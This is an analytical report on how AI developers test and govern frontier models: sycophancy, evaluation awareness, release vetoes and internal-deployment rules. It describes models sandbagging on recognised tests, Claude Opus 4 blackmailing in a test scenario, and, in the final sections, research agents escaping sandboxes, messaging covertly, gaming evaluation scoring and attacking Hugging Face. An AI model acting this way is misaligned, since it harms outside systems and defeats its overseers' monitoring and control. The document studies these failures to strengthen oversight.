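
OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

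The automated tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally produced good results. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

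OpenAI considered holding the update back over these doubts but launched it, mainly because users had responded well. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from users' feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

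The A/B test was a particularly poor check for this failure because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. More participants would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The thumbs-up ratings used in training had a similar flaw, so the company was relying on users' approval both to train the model and to evaluate it.

OpenAI then changed its launch review so that problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a release. It acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything, and committed to acting on testers' impressions even when the scores look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to the deployment process, planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, and promised to publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

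The expert testers were right about this update. OpenAI's account does not show how often such doubts are wrong, and delaying every update that felt odd to someone would hold back many harmless ones. The new rule lets reviewers stop a launch based on an impression, but they still have to decide which impressions to trust.

### A biology trial with older models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind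 and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

To guard against common errors, the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and did not tell the staff who assessed the samples which group had produced them. Participants succeeded on the main outcome if they grew cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a virus. Four people with AI did all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

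The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse at the work. The trial also could not rule out that they helped substantially, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

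Other results pointed to modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added after the trial, the researchers estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

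Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial started with Claude Opus 4 and added Opus 4.1 near the end, but by the time the results were published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A company about to release a new model could use the trial as a baseline and reuse its method, but the results would not measure the new model. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all change the outcome.

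Participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the researchers also needed time to recruit them and analyse the data. OpenAI, by comparison, released Astra 27 days after it first suspected a Critical capability. Developers can use a trial like this to check their faster tests, but they cannot run one for every model unless they are willing to wait for months.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. Companies that want to release their models would benefit from a finding of little effect, so the advance registration and blind assessment are especially valuable.

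The UK government gave a more worrying account in December 2025, based on two years of tests by its AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The trial's main outcome does not support that claim, although its results on cell growing and intermediate steps are more consistent with it.

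### When a model recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being evaluated. It might then behave well because it is being tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Repeating the test does not solve this problem. Ten thousand clean runs of a test the model recognises are good evidence of how it behaves in tests, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

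Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company considered the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. It also admitted that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. Staff therefore cannot simply identify and discard the affected results.

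METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, meaning how well the tests could detect the model not acting as intended. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind. It recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides a model's aims.

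Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations before its release and found that it sometimes took harmful actions beyond the limits of its task. The institute warned that the model might have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

One response is to make tests more like ordinary use. The 2026 version of Petri includes changes intended to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests, and OpenAI replays records of real programming work. Anthropic has new models continue real conversations in which users told an older model about suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Users shared these conversations anonymously through a feedback button. Some of the older model's answers were poor, so the new model sometimes has to change course mid-conversation.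 The test measures how well the new model recovers, which may differ from how well it would have handled the same person from the start.

### Do the tests mainly reassure?

Some critics argue that developers use test results to reassure the public without showing that the results support their claims. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that models often score highly on tests of dangerous abilities, and that companies usually don't explain why those scores are compatible with safety. The post also argues that developers do too little to bring out what their models can do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposed that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Cisco's researchers warned that relying only on single-prompt tests risks "safetywashing", or making a model look safer than the evidence warrants.

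Other critics think some tests exaggerate the danger. In July 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised evaluations of "scheming", which test whether a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports their complaint that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the press coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the situation to close off the model's other options.

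Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this approach as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a good reason to run the experiment, since a model that has blackmailed someone in a test clearly can do so. But the result does not show how often the model would do it in ordinary use. A developer makes the reverse mistake when it finds no failures in a short test and concludes that they will be rare after release.

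Red-teaming can also find faults that companies can then fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with a method for taking over the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites.

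This is strong evidence that expert red-teaming finds real problems. It is weaker evidence that red-teaming finds them before release, because the team tested the version OpenAI had already released, even though it had early access to the product.

Red-teamers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. However, the time its experts needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. A determined attacker can still spend that long, but casual users are more likely to give up, and the company has more time to detect the attempts.

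The institute's staff spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Some conditions favoured the model. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had switched off its safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave it an easier starting position than intended. But the institute thought better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The test therefore does not show how likely it is that the model could break into a particular company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still considered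 the result serious enough to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

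## Who writes the rules, and who can stop a release?

A bad test result stops a release only if someone with the authority to stop it acts on the result. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it together. Both companies' boards can intervene, but the executives who want to release a model also have a large say in the rules for releasing it.

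### Who drafts and amends the rules

OpenAI reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change and makes a recommendation. The proposal then follows OpenAI's ordinary decision procedure, so the chief executive or a delegate can approve a change to the thresholds that govern the company's own releases. The board does not have to vote on amendments, but it can reverse a decision.

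OpenAI has a more detailed procedure for changing its Frontier Governance Framework. Seven groups or officers may propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. Both bodies receive the changes "for oversight", but OpenAI does not require their approval. OpenAI has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons.

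Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The executives therefore cannot amend the policy alone. The board must consult the Trust but can act without its consent. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the procedure is in regular use.

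The other large developers disclose less. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves deployment decisions to executive officers or their delegates. The company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before adoption. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, refers to "senior-level decision-makers" without naming a body. Google DeepMind revises its framework regularly but does not say who must approve a new version.

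### Meta's rules for chatbots

Approval by several departments does not guarantee that a rule is sound. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

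The standards permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false claims about real people if it said the claims were untrue.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after Reuters published its report.

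Stone's explanation does not account for how rules that contradicted company policy passed so many reviewers. The reviewers may have been judging only whether an answer was tolerable, since the standards, according to the document, did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Responsibility may also have been split among too many people. A lawyer can check a rule for legal risk and an engineer can check whether graders will apply it consistently, while each assumes that someone else has asked whether the company should permit the behaviour at all. These explanations are guesses, because Reuters did not establish what each department checked, but it is clear that Meta withdrew the rules only after an outsider had read them.

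### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

The Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how severe harm could occur, decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a doubtful case, and can ask outside experts for an opinion. But it can only advise on releases. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by continuing to deliberate. If the group's members disagree, its chair decides what to recommend.

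OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The company's November 2026 account of its practices leaves the group's role less clear, stating only that the company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI's board had created the committee that May, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would oversee. Altman left in September, when it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

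The 2025 Preparedness Framework describes this power less directly. Under it, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. In November, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release.

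Both bodies depend on what OpenAI's staff test and report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about the employees who do much of this work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Whichever account is correct, a committee that meets occasionally can't easily compensate if the people who prepare its evidence lack expertise.

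### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other employees then check it for weak methods or missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Anthropic then sends the report, the feedback and the decision to the board and the Trust, neither of which normally has to approve the decision beforehand.

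Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model would add little risk because other developers already offer similar ones. If this or another comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. OpenAI also allows weaker safeguards when a rival has already raised the overall risk, but it leaves that decision to the chief executive under its ordinary procedure.

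The strength of this veto depends on who decides whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major role", and Anthropic does not give that decision to the board or the Trust. If the executives base their case on safeguards and mention competitors only in support, they can decide that the normal procedure is enough. The trustees would then see the report only after its approval and would have to argue that they should have voted on it.

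Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and oversees how the company carries it out. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan has a founder's standing to challenge the chief executive and understands the models well, but he also has an interest in the research that a strict reading of the policy could delay. The policy gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Since both must approve a Risk Report, each can arguably veto it.

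Under version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, Anthropic says the Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Its approval power lets the trustees prevent executives from choosing a friendly reviewer. Reviewers receive a report with almost nothing redacted and publish their disagreements and recommendations, but they cannot stop a release.

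The timetable further limits a reviewer's influence. Anthropic sends the report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the executives have normally made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards having external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. This would matter most in cases that need approval from the board and the Trust.

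### Google's councils

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might review and approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. Two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

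A model at a critical level needs an accepted safety case before general release, so the council in charge formally has a veto. But Google did not specify which of the three councils would handle a given case, or whether the chief executive of Google or Google DeepMind could overrule the council's decision.

### Appointment and removal

People who can lose their position for objecting may hesitate to object, even if they have a formal right to do so. The companies differ in how they fill these posts:

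| Body or officer | Who makes the appointment | How the position can end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Terms last one year, and leadership decides whether to renew them |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The same board can change the membership |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy's governance section | Not specified there |
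| Anthropic's board | The Trust elects a majority, and stockholders elect the rest | The Trust can replace the directors it elects |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees elect new ones | Terms last one year, and trustees can serve again |
| Google's councils | Not specified in the framework | Not specified there |

OpenAI's advisers are the most exposed to being dropped. The company says their one-year terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping experienced members, but they also let the chief executive drop a persistent critic when the year ends.

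Anthropic's trustees do not depend on the chief executive for their seats, and they could ultimately replace the chief executive through the board. But a supermajority of investors can change this arrangement. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, also told TIME in 2024 that even directors chosen by the Trust have duties to stockholders. A director who wanted to stop a profitable release would have to weigh those duties against the company's public mission, which the board is allowed to do because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

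OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal authority to remove him but could not make the decision last. A board considering blocking a major release would face some of the same pressure from staff and investors.

### The Deployment Safety Board

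OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review and approve the most powerful models before either company deployed them. Three episodes raised doubts about whether they followed that procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. He had heard this from others at OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

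Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that nobody told OpenAI's board that Microsoft had skipped the review, and that a director found out when an employee mentioned it in a hallway. Microsoft's admission doesn't confirm this part of the story.

Hagey also describes a meeting that winter about three additions to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

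The third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. Hagey's account supports the claim that Altman and Kwon gave conflicting answers, but it cannot establish whether Altman misled Murati or misunderstood something he had heard.

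The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The conclusion is about why the directors dismissed Altman, so it doesn't settle what he told Murati about the review.

The Deployment Safety Board had more formal power than today's Safety Advisory Group because the companies needed its approval for deployments. But it could not block a test it did not know about, so the companies also needed a clear rule on which models and tests counted as deployments, and someone to check that the board had approved each one.

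### Would internal auditors help?

Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed such a check in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who examine whether the company's controls work. They report to the board of directors instead of the managers they examine. Many large companies use a model in which product teams manage their own risks, a separate risk or compliance department supports and challenges them, and internal auditors assess both.

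An auditor could have detected the failures around GPT-4 fairly easily, by listing every test involving outside users and every new version, then looking for the matching approval. Toner did this for three additions, but a part-time director can't check every launch. An auditor could also find out whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen a Safeguards Report before the chief executive acted, or whether staff had dropped a test when the schedule became tight.

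Some developers already have checks on whether they follow their own rules. Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance and commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether staff followed the main procedures but not the outcome of their decisions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews but doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of management.

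Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on whether they can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI because an auditor can confirm that staff ran a biology test and sent the score to the right people, but may not know whether the test was good. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed the tests that the launch review required, so an auditor who checked the launch against the rules of the time could have approved the process that allowed the failure.

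Auditors also tend to work after the release decision. They can tell the board that a release lacked approval, but they cannot stop one unless the company gives them that power.

### A named owner and a working stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable for failing to act. A right to warn or recommend doesn't meet this definition, so the Safety Advisory Group would not have control of a release.

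The paper calls on every company to state publicly who can block a release and who is accountable for approving one. To be satisfactory, the answer must include a named decision owner, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop a release that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its way of stopping a release should say so. The number could be how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative, according to the paper, than how many releases were stopped.

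The published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic meet only part of this standard. Both companies assign the decision to identifiable posts and date their rules. But OpenAI lets the chief executive delegate the decision, so it would need to publish who made each decision. Neither company's framework requires it to publish how many decisions changed after an objection.

OpenAI reported in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the company can stop a release when its leaders want to. A harder test would be for the Safety and Security Committee to stop a release that the chief executive wanted. A company could rehearse this by giving its committee a realistic but fictional case and having outsiders watch what happens, including whether the engineers obey an order to stop.

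The paper also recommends keeping a record of each consequential decision. Staff would note who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. They would have to record objections before the decision, because an objection added later could make it look as though the company had considered a warning that came too late to matter. The public would see the decision owner's name, but objectors' names would stay with a supervisor so that junior employees could object without being punished.

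Rosenbacke and colleagues want these records to include earlier decisions, such as which training environments to filter and which incidents to treat as minor. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but OpenAI did not understand its wider importance until an audit in July. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that monitoring was not running on the model involved because the company had underestimated what it could do. The agents attacked during testing, so a veto over the final release would have come too late. A record might have shown who decided to run the test without monitoring, but it would not necessarily have led that person to estimate the model's abilities correctly.

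Naming a single owner also has risks. That person may become a scapegoat for a decision that many people shaped, or may refuse reasonable releases to protect their reputation. The paper compares an overcautious owner to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. It proposes reviewing whether the owner disclosed the evidence and responded to warnings, instead of judging only by the result. This seems fair, but reviewers who know that a release ended badly will find it hard to ignore that.

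The historical evidence for the proposal is suggestive. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and automatic halts in stock trading, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. To show that starting small usually works, they would also need to count the small rules that people abandoned.

### The case against an absolute veto

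The paper uses a rocket launch as a model. Before lift-off, each station reports whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. For AI, this could mean that any member of a safety group can block a release, even if the chief executive or the other members disagree.

Giving more people a veto makes it more likely that a safe release will be blocked by mistake. Suppose any one of ten reviewers can block a release, and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe releases, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects to a given safe release is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of safe releases would be blocked. Real reviewers share evidence and influence each other, so the percentage blocked would probably be lower.

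Blocking a release can also leave people less safe. A new version may fix a weakness in the old one, and defenders may need a model's skills to repair their systems before attackers find the flaws. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group at first. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the release might have had to choose between exposing the public to attacks and withholding the tools from everyone. A veto over every change could also keep a faulty update in use when a company needs to withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o.

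People would blame the veto holder for a disaster after a release but would rarely notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. This encourages the veto holder to be too cautious, just as revenue and competition encourage the chief executive to take too much risk. If nobody can overrule the veto holder, the company has moved unchecked power from the chief executive to the veto holder. The chief executive would then have a strong reason to control who gets the post.

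Even so, the safety group should have more than an advisory role. A "no-go" in a launch countdown normally holds the launch until the people in charge resolve the problem. AI companies could similarly let the safety group suspend a release for a fixed period and send its written objection directly to the board committee. The chief executive could answer the objection but could not proceed until the committee had decided. A false alarm would then delay a release by days or weeks, and no single reviewer could block a model indefinitely.

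Even this arrangement works only if the objection still stands at the time of the formal decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger in the cold. The night before the launch, after NASA officials challenged the recommendation, the engineers' managers overruled them. Before the final launch decision, the company told NASA that it supported the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

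## Do the rules cover models that have not been released?

The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it would not have reached a launch review. OpenAI had some rules for unreleased models at the time, but the strictest did not apply to this model. The company has since added rules for training and testing models and for letting staff use them.

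### How an unreleased model can do harm

Testing an AI model in-house can endanger people outside the company, unlike in-house testing in most industries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compared AI to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. A model under test runs on computers with network connections, so if it gets out of the test environment, it can reach systems that belong to others.

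People can also misuse an unreleased model. Researchers often work with versions that rarely refuse, so a malicious employee or a thief could get the model's full abilities without the protections in customers' versions. A misaligned model could do damage that is harder to notice, such as falsifying results or misdirecting research, because models now write much of the code that developers use to build and monitor later models. By the time the next model is reviewed for launch, it might be too late to undo this damage.

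On 20 July, OpenAI described a smaller failure in a model built for long tasks. During an internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

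OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. It added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each action alone, then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low-severity, including a failed attempt, made without a good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments.

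### What the rules required before the July test

The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the prototype was not rated Critical. The framework's rule on large-scale internal deployment did not clearly apply either, because the agents in July were taking a test rather than doing practical work for staff.

Staff have to run cybersecurity evaluations before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, because the evaluations are how they find out. They also switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the model may have the fewest protections when staff know least about what it can do.

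OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed some abilities for research without setting thresholds for them. They included two that mattered in July, working for long periods without direction and undermining safeguards.

That left isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The company also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitoring covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began.

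DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed executives months earlier to warn that new models were not being monitored properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times had seen the messages. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took all security concerns seriously.

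### The signs that OpenAI missed

The agents were supposed to work separately and, in most cases, without internet access. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which staff could have noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the service as a message board, and some reached the internet through it. | An internal team saw an agent doing both, but the significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident. |
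| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought the service down, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. |
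| 7 July | The immediate repairs were complete. | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board. | Staff did not detect it until 19 July. |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its systems.

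OpenAI's staff had detected the problem at least three times before the attack. The information did not reach the right people, and those who had it did not treat it as a reason to stop. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July were not aware of it. The July responders repaired a damaged service, as they might have done after an ordinary break-in, and the evaluations restarted before anyone had established why the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems or whether they would do it again.

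The company also had trouble finding every copy of the model afterwards. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. Six days later, they found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down.

### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI concluded that weak monitoring, misaligned training and a poor response to early signs had all contributed. In its blog post of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report of the same day it wrote only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

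OpenAI also described the attack as an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been unusual, but agents had been sending messages and getting around internet restrictions since May, which makes it harder to attribute the attack to bad luck.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than a thousand transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Many recognised that they were acting unethically and outside their task but went ahead.

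OpenAI asked the investigators to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes. The investigators can therefore explain what the agents did that week, but the account of why employees let the evaluations continue comes mostly from OpenAI.

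OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their text. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including interviews with staff, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. ITPro reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, has cited the attack as evidence of a loss of control.

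### A deadline for stopping

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August gave staff time to rebuild the research environment and extend monitoring. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the work needs.

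OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If that alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the evaluation, since they had already traced the alert to real activity.

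OpenAI also promised to set out which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. It already had a plan for AI safety incidents, but misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security problems.

In a replay of the July incident, the expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, Business Today reports. That would have given the team more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the replay was a favourable test.

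On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. After the first internet access in May, OpenAI had taken almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Detection was much faster in September, but the isolation failed again, two months after OpenAI began to strengthen it.

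OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a separate off switch into each experiment. Someone still has to give the order, so the rule on pausing matters as much as the speed of the switch. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

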